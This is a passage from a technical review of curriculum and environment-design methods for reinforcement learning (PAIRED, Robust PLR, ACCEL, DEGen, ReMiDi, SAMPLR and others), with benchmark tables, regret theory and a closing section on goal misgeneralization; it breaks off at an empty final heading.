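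Real critics are less accurate than this one. Rutherford and colleagues later found that both scores correlate poorly with learnability, according to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

### Mazes with 25 walls

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods in mazes with up to 25 pieces of wall, training ten students per method for 250 million steps. PLR and Robust PLR both used MaxMC and replayed levels half the time, so the main difference between them was whether the student learned from new levels. The table shows average scores, out of 1, on four of the eight test mazes and across all eight. "Maze" is a hand-designed layout with many dead ends, and PerfectMaze generates a new maze for each attempt.

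| Test maze | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

After 250 million steps, Robust PLR's average exceeds PLR's by no more than the standard error of either. Jiang and colleagues report that Robust PLR does significantly better than both PLR and domain randomization after the same number of gradient updates, but Robust PLR needs twice as many simulation steps to make those updates. Training for 250 million steps took about 40 hours with domain randomization and 100 hours with the PLR methods.

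Students trained with Robust PLR learned to solve mazes by roughly following the wall on their right, a strategy that does not depend on any particular layout. The replayed mazes also became harder during training, with longer and longer routes to the goal. The random generator never changed, so this increase came only from selecting which mazes to replay.

The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the number of walls. Jiang and colleagues point out that Dennis and colleagues had given PAIRED 50 pieces of wall but their domain randomization baseline only 25. When both methods had 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. After 500 million steps with 50 walls, domain randomization and all the replay methods succeeded on nearly every attempt at most test mazes. These methods performed similarly on the two kinds of maze that remained difficult.

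This weakens the original evidence for PAIRED and limits the case for PLR. Selection helped when random mazes were too sparse to resemble the test mazes, but adding walls to the random mazes removed most of its advantage. A designer might not know in advance which setting to change. Jiang and colleagues also used three of the test mazes, including Labyrinth and Maze, to choose their methods' settings.

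### Racing on Formula One tracks

In CarRacing, the student steers, accelerates and brakes using images of the track from above. It earns reward for each new section of track it covers and loses a little at every time step. The generator places up to 12 control points, which define the track as a smooth closed curve. Jiang and colleagues trained ten students per method for 5 million steps and tested them on the 20 Formula One tracks, which are too complex to describe with 12 points.

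| Method | Mean score on 20 tracks |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| Domain randomization | 341 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 534 |

Robust PLR had the highest mean by a statistically significant margin, although it made half as many gradient updates as PLR. It also scored higher than domain randomization on all 20 tracks. On many tracks, its worst result in ten attempts tended to be better than the other methods' worst results, which suggests that it made students more reliable as well as faster. Both PLR methods used positive value loss here, so the choice of score does not explain the difference between them.

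Domain randomization did fairly well because the dense reward gives the student something to learn on almost any track, and random tracks sometimes contain the sharp turns found on the test circuits. PLR's advantage also depended on tuning. Compared with the mazes, it worked best with a larger buffer, more weight on staleness, and replay probabilities proportional to scores instead of ranks. Jiang and colleagues chose these settings partly by testing on three of the 20 test tracks.

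For comparison, they tested one trained copy of AttentionAgent, the best existing CarRacing agent, which had learned from 8.2 billion steps. Its average score of 477 was lower than Robust PLR's, but it scored higher than Robust PLR on half of the tracks.

PAIRED failed badly because of the same problem that Mediratta and colleagues later tried to fix. By the end of training, the protagonist could no longer complete even the original game's ordinary random tracks, and it had learned less than a student trained on randomly chosen tracks would have.

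### Adding replay to PAIRED

REPAIRED keeps PAIRED's learned generator and gives the protagonist and antagonist each a replay buffer. When the generator builds a new level, both agents play it without learning, and the generator receives its usual PAIRED reward. In the other episodes, each agent trains on a level from its own buffer. In theory, the generator and the replay mechanism both maximize regret, so any Nash equilibrium gives the protagonist a minimax regret policy.

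That proof assumes the generator is rewarded with true regret. Its actual reward depends on the antagonist, so the players can get stuck, as in PAIRED. For example, Jiang writes, both agents could perfect a single level while the generator builds nothing else. Jiang adds that random differences between the agents and noise in the generator's input seem to reduce the problem in practice.

REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED, raised the mean maze score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the racing score from 19 to 293. But it only matched domain randomization in the mazes and did worse on the racing tracks. Robust PLR, which uses the same kind of curator with a random generator, did better in both settings. In these experiments, the gains came from selecting levels rather than from learning to generate them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few features of a level, in which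 case random search would find high-regret levels quickly.

### What the guarantee and the buffer depend on

Like the theorems about PAIRED, these do not show that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, as Jiang and colleagues stress. They also assume a curator that can find the highest-regret level in the whole family. The actual curator chooses from a buffer of 4,000 mazes or 8,000 tracks, and its regret estimates can miss levels the student has never solved.

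Replay methods also depend completely on the levels that the generator proposes. Robust PLR can return to a level only after drawing it at random, a limitation that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also identifies. If half of 250 million steps go to new mazes of at most 250 steps each, the curator receives at least 500,000 random mazes. That is enough if one maze in a thousand is useful, but it will probably miss a structure that appears once in ten million. Jiang and colleagues expect random search to become ineffective in more complex families with many parameters, where improving how levels are proposed could matter more than improving how they are selected.

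## Finding useful levels when random generation rarely produces them (2021–2026)

Replay can return only to levels that the generator has already proposed. If one random level in 10,000 is informative, the chance that a batch of 5,000 contains at least one is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A teacher would need about 30,000 levels to raise the chance of including an informative one to 95%. It also has to recognize that level as informative. If the student solves informative levels one time in ten and attempts each level in the batch once, it has only about a 5% chance of solving an informative one.

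Random generation rarely produces useful levels when those levels need several features at once. If five features each appear independently in a tenth of random levels, only one level in 100,000 has all five. Since 2021, researchers have tried screening far more levels, editing promising ones, designing the task together with the level, and building levels with generators that use better information.

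### Screening tasks from a pool of billions

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games, and screened tasks within it. The training tasks changed in response to the agent's behavior, and each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand and its screening method to train a successor agent, AdA. An XLand task combines a world with a game. The game sets the goal and, in the new version, the rules for how objects turn into other objects. The agent earns reward only when the goal is satisfied. During training it gets up to six trials at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, so it can learn from its mistakes without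 changing its weights. The team drew AdA's single-player tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

Before training on a task, the current agent and a "no-op" policy that never acts each play it ten times. The task must meet four conditions, with scores expressed as fractions of the trial's duration.

| Condition | Tasks it should remove |
|---|---|
| The no-op policy never scores above 1.1 | Tasks that reward doing nothing |
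| The agent scores 0.4 or more in at most five episodes | Tasks the agent has mastered |
| The agent beats the no-op policy's best score at least once, or falls below its worst score at least three times, by a margin of 0.01 | Tasks where the agent's actions make no difference |
| The agent's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.01 | Tasks that always end the same way |

Both policies always score zero on an impossible task, so it fails the last two conditions. The first condition may have no effect with this threshold, because no score can exceed 1.0 if a satisfied goal earns a reward of 1 per time step.

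If a task ends in either a high score or zero, and doing nothing earns zero, the filter admits the task when the agent succeeds in one to five of its ten episodes. The chance of admission is about 10% for a task that the agent solves 1% of the time, 65% at a success rate of 10%, 92% at 30%, 62% at 50% and 3% at 80%. The filter favors tasks that the agent usually fails but sometimes solves.

The team compared this filter with uniform sampling and with a version of Robust PLR that scored tasks by the critic's errors in the last trial only, because large errors in earlier trials may just mean the agent is still exploring. The filter and PLR both clearly outperformed uniform sampling on new tasks and learned faster for the same amount of computation. PLR did better than the filter, especially when the agent had many trials. Each result comes from a single training run, although the team reports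 that its runs varied little.

The filter needs little knowledge of the tasks beyond an action that does nothing and a score scale on which to set its seven thresholds. However, it can only select tasks that are already in the pool. AdA failed a hand-designed task that requires using one object as a tool to move another, although human players solved it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

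### Editing levels that are already useful

A teacher can also look for new levels close to ones that have already proved useful. In the example with five features, random generation needs 100,000 levels on average to produce all five at once. If a teacher can add one feature at a time, with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt, it needs only about 50 edits. This works only if the intermediate levels also score well enough for the teacher to keep them.

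Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added editing to Robust PLR. They call the method ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. It repeats the following steps:

1. The student trains on high-scoring levels from the buffer.
2. The program makes a few random changes to those levels, such as adding or removing walls or moving the goal.
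3. The student plays the edited levels without learning from them.
4. Edited levels with a high enough score enter the buffer, where they can later undergo further edits.

ACCEL scores levels by positive value loss, one of Robust PLR's two regret estimates. In the standard version, the buffer starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, so all complexity comes from editing. ACCEL assumes that small changes to a level usually cause small changes in regret. A single added wall can violate this assumption by closing off the goal, but the resulting maze gets a low score and does not enter the buffer.

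Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL in mazes with up to 60 wall pieces and on BipedalWalker tracks, where eight parameters control the stumps, stairs, pits and ground roughness. An edit to a track raises or lowers one of these parameters by a fixed amount. The table shows average success on 12 test mazes over five runs and average return on six kinds of test track over ten runs. On the standard hard track, a return of 300 counts as solving the task.

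| Method | Mazes | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adversary | 5% | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| ALP-GMM | not tested | 79 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy levels | 90% | 203 |

The maze results for PAIRED and the worst-case adversary come from earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues that used a different training length. The other maze comparisons use equal numbers of updates and similar numbers of simulation steps (369 million for ACCEL and 327 million for Robust PLR).

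ACCEL's advantage also extended to larger mazes. In randomly generated mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, students trained with ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for Robust PLR. At 101 × 101 tiles, the rates fell to 8% and 4%.

To test whether the edits mattered, Parker-Holder and colleagues ran a shorter experiment that replaced them with an equal number of new random mazes. Average success fell from 79% to 58%. When a trained neural network chose the edits, average success was 74%, no better than with random edits. The size of ACCEL's advantage is less certain, because its average success varied widely across the later experiments by Mediratta and colleagues.

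Starting from easy levels made little difference in the mazes but raised the average walking return from 141 to 203. Choosing those levels is the main use ACCEL makes of domain knowledge, because someone has to know which levels are easy. An empty room is an obvious choice for a maze. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that in hide-and-seek, a level that is simple for the agent may need a more complex design.

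Repeated editing can also fill the buffer with levels descended from the same few ancestors. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a 4,000-level buffer that received only edited levels with a 10,000-level buffer that also received some new random ones. In the smaller buffer, more of the top levels descended from just ten ancestors, and the student did worse on test levels. The buffers differed in both size and supply of random levels, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

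### What ACCEL's lower cost buys

ACCEL took the idea of evolving levels from POET, which maintains a population of agents and terrains. POET mutates the terrains, keeps those on which the return is between 50 and 300, and favors novel ones. Each POET agent specializes in a particular terrain, whereas ACCEL trains a single agent for all levels.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained ACCEL on POET's five-parameter version of BipedalWalker. They used POET's definition of an extremely challenging track, which combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL's buffer accumulated more and more of these tracks, even though ACCEL has no bonus for novelty. On newly generated tracks of this kind, its students succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for Robust PLR and 2% for ALP-GMM.

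ACCEL's students also attempted six parameter settings that POET had solved. Their average success rate was 12% on one setting and at most 3% on the others, although nine of the ten students succeeded at least once. The test was harder for ACCEL than for POET, because POET had to solve only one fixed track for each setting, while ACCEL's students faced a new track on every attempt.

Parker-Holder and colleagues say in one passage that ACCEL used less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, and in another that it used less than 0.05%. Since ACCEL trained for 2.07 billion steps, the first figure implies that POET used more than 414 billion and the second more than 4 trillion. Either way, ACCEL needed far less computation, and it ran on a single graphics processor. But it did not reproduce POET's results, since POET's specialists could solve particular terrains that ACCEL's generalist nearly always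 failed.

### Designing the task together with the level

In most of these experiments, the student has the same task on every level, such as reaching the goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025) varies the task as well as the level. In its version of Minigrid, the student might be told to "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and it earns a reward only after completing the last step.

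If a program draws instructions and levels independently, many instructions name objects that are not in the level. Suppose a random level contains any named object with probability 30%. A one-step instruction is then possible in at most 30% of levels, and one that names five independently chosen objects in at most 0.24%. Naming only objects that are present helps but does not guarantee a solution, because the key to a locked door may lie behind that door.

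Furelos-Blanco and colleagues represent each instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of states and transitions that records which steps the student has completed. Their method, ATLAS, applies Robust PLR or ACCEL to pairs made up of one instruction and one level. The ACCEL version can edit the level's rooms and objects, or add, remove or replace steps in the instruction.

It can also create new pairs from partial successes. If the student finds the ball but not the red square, one edit makes finding the ball the whole task, an easier task that the student has already completed once. Another edit starts a new level from the point the student reached, with only the red square left to find, so the student can practice that step without finding the ball again.

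The researchers drew instructions of one to five steps independently of the levels, which had up to six rooms. They trained five students per method and tested them on a large sample of pairs of instructions and levels. Students trained with domain randomization solved almost none of these pairs. Robust PLR and ACCEL did far better and had similar averages, but ACCEL did better on the pairs where students performed worst. On 150 hand-designed problems, the two methods ended up about equal, although ACCEL learned faster at first. A version of ACCEL that started with one room, one object and one-step instructions also did well.

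Robust PLR's strong results suggest that selection can still work when most random pairs are impossible, as long as some are easy enough to get learning started. One-step instructions probably got learning started here. ATLAS requires more preparation than ordinary replay because designers have to define which events count as steps, write a program that detects them, and specify valid edits to the instructions.

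### Building the level as the student explores

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) returned to training a generator in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes of this kind, the student can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall. The door blocks every route to the goal in only a few mazes, and the student needs those to learn what the key is for.

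PAIRED can get stuck here if its antagonist never learns to use the key. Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

The Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) method builds only the part of the maze that the student can see. Whenever new tiles come into the student's 5 × 5 view, the generator fills them with floor, wall, goal, key or door before the student moves again. It therefore uses no actions on areas that the student never visits. DEGen also divides the estimated regret among the student's time steps. The generator receives the part that follows each of its choices before it makes the next one, rather than a single reward for the whole maze.

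This design changes what a level is, because the finished maze depends on the student's path. The generator could, in principle, always put the goal on the side the student has not yet explored. Mead and colleagues start the student at a random position and push the generator toward a fixed mix of objects, which keeps the mazes varied.

DEGen also uses a new regret estimate, maximized negative advantage (MNA). Let V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ be the critic's predictions over n steps. Ignoring discounting and rewards along the way, the basic quantity is

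G⁽ⁿ⁾ = max(V₀, V₁, …, Vₙ) − Vₙ

For example, the critic might predict 0.30 at a junction, 0.60 in a promising corridor and 0.10 after a wrong turn. Then G⁽²⁾ = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, an estimate of how much the student lost by leaving a good position. Positive value loss excludes this drop because it counts only results better than predicted. MNA combines these differences over several values of n and averages them over the episode.

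If the critic wrongly predicts success in an unsolvable maze, the maze could get a high MNA score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that are currently too hard, so MNA still depends on the student first solving a level.

The table shows each setting's average success on eight hand-designed mazes over eight runs. The column headings give the size of the training mazes. MaxMC is the older regret estimate based on the student's best return so far.

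| Method | No key, 13 × 13 | Key, 13 × 13 | Key, 17 × 17 | Key, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | not reported | not reported |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | not reported | not reported |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 57% | 31% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first, with MNA | 34% | 8% | not reported | not reported |
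| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

In the small mazes with a key, changing PLR's score mattered more than replacing random generation. MNA raised PLR's average from 29% to 84%, while PLR with positive value loss reached only 3%. PLR with MaxMC did worse than domain randomization, so selecting levels with a poor score can be worse than not selecting them at all.

DEGen's advantage is clearest in the largest mazes, where both replay methods fall far behind. At 17 × 17, DEGen and PLR with MNA perform almost equally well. DEGen depends on both its generator and the MNA regret estimate. When Mead and colleagues trained the generator with either of the older regret estimates, DEGen did no better than domain randomization.

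Within each setting, the methods made the same number of student updates but used different amounts of computing time. In the small mazes, a DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with about 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Replay therefore makes better use of computing time in settings where the results are similar. The comparison at 21 × 21 does not show how PLR would perform with as much computing time as DEGen.

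Editing levels remained competitive in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the student pushes boxes onto storage locations. Most random levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and students trained with domain randomization solved none of the 20 test levels. ACCEL with MaxMC averaged 51% and DEGen 49%. Mead and colleagues suggest that ACCEL did well because its edits could add or remove one box and its storage location at a time, which changes the difficulty gradually. Using MNA instead of MaxMC lowered ACCEL's average to 21%.

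DEGen requires an explicit mapping from the level's parameters to what the student sees. In a grid, each tile in view corresponds to one choice by the generator. In a 3D game or a robot simulation, determining which parameters affect the current view is much harder, and Mead and colleagues identify this as the method's main limitation. They suggest that a world model, a network that learns to generate observations directly, might remove the need for a hand-written mapping.

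### Writing levels as programs

A generator that fills in tiles cannot change a game's rules. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, a method in which a language model writes each level as a Python program. The program can change the terrain, the student's starting equipment, the strength of its enemies and the goal. The researchers tested DiCode in Craftax, a game in which the student gathers resources, progresses through dungeons and fights enemies.

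For each new level, DiCode selects a parent from the earlier levels that the student solves at least half the time. The parent must have no offspring yet, or only offspring that the student solves less than a quarter of the time. The new level is therefore meant to be a step between a level the student can handle and one that proved too hard. DiCode chooses each parent from the eligible levels with probability proportional to its learnability.

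The language model receives the student's success rates and a description of the selected level. It writes a description of a new level, then turns that description into code. A short test run removes programs that crash but does not show that the goal is reachable, so whether a level is useful becomes clear only from the student's later results. The full game always receives 20% of the training steps, and new and stored levels share the rest.

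Craftax also rewards easy actions such as eating and collecting resources, so the student initially had little incentive to pursue the new goals. A level could appear too hard when the student was simply not pursuing its goal. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal, equal to at least twice the student's latest average return in the full game.

DiCode's average return was 17% higher than the strongest baseline's, and its students sometimes won late-game fights that students trained with earlier methods never won. More capable language models also produced better training levels. However, DiCode relies on much more domain knowledge than random editing. The researchers supplied a description of Craftax, example programs, an interface to the game engine and a set of initial training levels.

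## What a minimax regret guarantee leaves out (2022–2025)

Even if a teacher could measure regret exactly and always find the levels where it is highest, its student might still fail mazes it could have learned to solve. A minimax regret policy only has to keep its largest regret as low as possible, so its regret on every other level can be anywhere below that maximum.

### Regret that no student can reduce

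Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with two T-shaped mazes. In each, the student walks up a corridor to a junction. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, and the student cannot see which. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, and taking the wrong arm gives −1.

If the student turns left with probability q, its expected return in the left-hand maze is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. A policy made for that maze alone would always turn left and get a return of 1, so the student's regret is 2(1 − q). In the right-hand maze, its regret is 2q. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 1. Training cannot lower this maximum below 1, so the regret is irreducible.

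The family also contains ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing for failing, so regret on them cannot exceed 0.9. At equilibrium, a regret-maximizing teacher therefore samples each T-maze half the time and never samples an ordinary maze. A student's largest regret is 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all. Both policies are minimax regret policies, and training stops before the failing student can learn to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

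### Solving the game in rounds

Their remedy is a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which breaks ties between minimax regret policies by playing the game repeatedly:

1. The student and teacher play the ordinary minimax regret game until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The student's behavior becomes fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher sampled. A situation here means the full history of observations and actions.
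3. The teacher loses access to those levels, and the two play again on the rest.
4. The rounds continue until the teacher has sampled every level.

In the example, the first round leaves a regret of 1 on the T-mazes. In the second round the teacher can choose only ordinary mazes, so the student has to learn them.

Beukman and colleagues prove that the student still has a minimax regret policy after every round. Its regret on the removed levels stays the same, and its largest regret on the remaining levels never rises. The improvement is limited when levels look alike. If an ordinary maze begins with the same corridor and junction as the T-mazes, the student must still turn at random there, even if a left turn is correct in every ordinary maze.

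Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates these rounds with Robust PLR. It fills one buffer with high-regret levels for a fixed number of steps, then starts another, excluding any level the student cannot tell apart from those in earlier buffers. ReMiDi trains a single network throughout, but updates it only on the parts of an episode that could not have occurred on an earlier buffer's levels.

### Where training stagnated

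Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with Robust PLR, giving both methods the exact regret. When the teacher could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes, and its students did poorly on held-out mazes. ReMiDi's students did better because it stopped training on T-mazes after the first round. In another experiment, the teacher could blindfold the student by blanking out its observations. Robust PLR then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels. ReMiDi again did better, although Robust PLR's students still solved many test mazes.

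A game with 64 levers shows the most extreme form of stagnation. One lever pays +1 and the others −1, and the teacher decides whether the student can see which lever is correct. When the answer is hidden, all payoffs are ten times as large. A random guess then earns 10 × (1/64 − 63/64) ≈ −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7. Regret cannot exceed 2 when the answer is visible, so maximizing regret favors hidden answers. ReMiDi and Robust PLR both succeeded about once in 64 attempts when the answer was hidden, which is the best possible. When it was visible, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly, while Robust PLR's students failed because they had almost never seen such a level.

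The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk while the teacher distorted its movements. On others it had to guess an arbitrary action and received a large reward or penalty depending on its guess. The table gives the average return over ten runs for undisturbed walking.

| Robot | Worst-case adversary | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
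| Half-Cheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Often a single policy can do well on every level, which leaves no irreducible regret. They also suggest that current regret estimates are too inaccurate for the problem to appear in full, in which case better estimates could make it worse. ReMiDi needs to know whether a history could have arisen on an earlier level. They could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

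### Practice that distorts the student's beliefs

A student that cannot see everything has to guess the rest, and good guesses depend on how common each possibility is. A teacher that selects levels changes those frequencies. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that trains on icy roads far more often than it will encounter them once deployed.

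Suppose 5% of road sections are icy, and the car feels a slight slip on 80% of icy sections and 10% of dry ones. After a slip, the probability of ice is

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

If the teacher makes half of all sections icy, the same calculation gives 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. The student learns to respond to every slip as if ice were almost certain, so it will drive too cautiously on real roads. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does no harm when the student's observations leave no uncertainty, such as when it sees a wall directly in front of it, because how often the teacher builds walls is then irrelevant.

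The simplest correction, called naive grounding, always draws the hidden parameters from their true distribution and lets the teacher choose only the other parameters. This keeps the student's beliefs accurate, but the teacher can no longer give the student extra practice on ice.

Their method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), keeps that extra practice. The teacher chooses a track with a lot of ice, and the student drives on it. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice according to its true probability, given everything the student has experienced in the episode. Both simulators carry out the student's action, but the policy update uses only the reward and next state from the second. The student therefore faces difficult situations more often than it would on typical roads, but it learns from consequences that occur at realistic rates.

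Jiang and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, a student trained with SAMPLR acts almost optimally under the true probabilities in the situations that arise on any level, even rare ones. Training directly on the true distribution guarantees this only on average across levels. SAMPLR requires knowledge of the true distribution and a simulator that can return to any chosen state.

### Fruit and black ice

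In one test, the student passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The student can't see which fruit is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always eating the banana therefore gives an average reward of 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple.

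A regret-maximizing teacher makes this choice unstable. A student that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the teacher shows it apple levels. Once the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, and the teacher switches to those. At equilibrium the student eats the banana 10/13 of the time, or 77%, which earns about 2.8 under the true probabilities, only a small loss. In the experiment, however, Robust PLR kept switching the correct fruit and never gave the student a stable task. Robust PLR did worst of the methods tested, while domain randomization leveled off at a return of about 1.0. Robust PLR with naive grounding did best and solved levels with more rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the hidden parameter affects only the final reward.

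The other test added invisible black ice to CarRacing. During training, about 6% of each track was icy on average. The table shows mean scores on the Formula One tracks over ten runs.

| Share of track with ice | DR | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
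| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

With the usual amount of ice, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed equally well, so the extra practice on ice did not make SAMPLR's students too cautious. At 40% ice and above, SAMPLR outperformed the other methods by a statistically significant margin.

Robust PLR's bias was the opposite of that in the self-driving example. It trained students on less ice than domain randomization did, probably because scores, and therefore regret, can be higher on tracks without ice. A designer may not be able to predict which way a regret-based teacher will distort the frequencies.

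SAMPLR's experiments use a perfect second simulator and exact probabilities, which would be harder to obtain in practice. The method also assumes that the teacher keeps sampling every level that can occur in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that irreducible regret breaks this assumption, because the teacher can end up sampling only the highest-regret levels.

### What convergence proofs cover

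The guarantees of ReMiDi and SAMPLR, like those of PAIRED and Robust PLR, apply only at an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one. PAIRED's theory assumes that the student chooses from a finite list of policies, but in practice both players adjust neural network weights. Existing theory gives no general guarantee that gradient training will converge in such a game.

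Their method, NCC, replaces the level-building network with a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N over a fixed buffer of N levels. If sᵢ is the student's regret on level i, the teacher maximizes

Σ yᵢsᵢ + c · H(y), where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

The entropy H(y) is highest when all levels are equally likely, and the constant c sets its weight. With this term, the teacher has exactly one best response to any student, in which yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/c).

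The entropy term would also ease regret stagnation. With c = 0.05, a value that Monette and colleagues used in Minigrid, an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9 is exp(−2) ≈ 14% as likely to be sampled as a T-maze with a regret of 1. If the buffer held two T-mazes and 998 of these ordinary mazes, more than 98% of the training would be in the ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues accept that stronger entropy terms can help, but object that the teacher still uses samples on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn.

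Monette and colleagues prove convergence under the following conditions:

- The number of levels, the length of episodes and the size of rewards are all finite.
- The policy changes smoothly with its weights and gives every action some minimum probability.
- The teacher gives every level some minimum probability.
- The student learns much more slowly than the teacher, and batches are large enough.

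Under these conditions, for any chosen ε, the student at some point in training reaches weights where the gradient of its worst-case objective is smaller than ε. The bound on the number of updates contains a term proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can require sixteen times as many updates.

This result is much weaker than a minimax regret guarantee. A small gradient means only that a small change in the weights would bring little improvement. A student that almost never solves any level also has a gradient near zero, so it would count as converged under the theorem. The proof also covers only the levels in the buffer and does not show that the final policy is as good as the best one reached during training.

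The version of NCC that Monette and colleagues tested departs from the theory because doing so worked better. It uses PPO and usually replaces low-scoring levels in the buffer with new ones. Some versions also use learnability instead of regret. The proof does not cover these versions because the teacher's gain no longer equals the student's loss.

The experiments compared NCC with domain randomization, PLR and a method that selects levels by learnability, using ten runs each. In Minigrid, where a program can compute the exact regret, NCC with regret as the score did far better than every other method on the worst-case solvable mazes. NCC improved average success most in XLand-Minigrid, a grid-world version of XLand, but only with learnability as the score. In Craftax, it performed about as well as a simpler method that selects levels by the same generalized learnability score. The Minigrid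 result suggests that exact regret can produce robust students, but the convergence proof does not explain it, because the proof covers a different algorithm from the one tested.

### Learning the intended goal

The guarantee has one benefit that average success on familiar levels does not measure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to run to the corner rather than to the cheese, and in a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, it would still navigate skillfully to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a proxy for the intended goal.

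Only some levels, called distinguishing levels, separate the proxy goal from the true goal. In these levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can get far less than the best possible return on the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, both goals require the same behavior, so training the mouse there doesn't favor either goal.

The first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training levels, that policy may pursue the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most ε. For example, if 1% of mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner can be within 0.01 of the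 best average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that training will produce it.

The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any new mix of levels from the same family, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original distribution. The student sees the whole level and can act optimally on each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its regret on the new mix cannot exceed that.

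That last step excludes irreducible regret by assumption. When the student sees only part of the level, the bound grows by the lowest achievable worst-case regret. In a family that includes the T-mazes, this adds 1, which is more than the maximum reward in an ordinary maze, so the bound would not constrain behavior in ordinary mazes. The theorem also assumes that the reward correctly reflects the intended goal on distinguishing levels and that training can include such levels. If the teacher only approximately maximizes regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the teacher's error.

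### How rare the revealing levels can be

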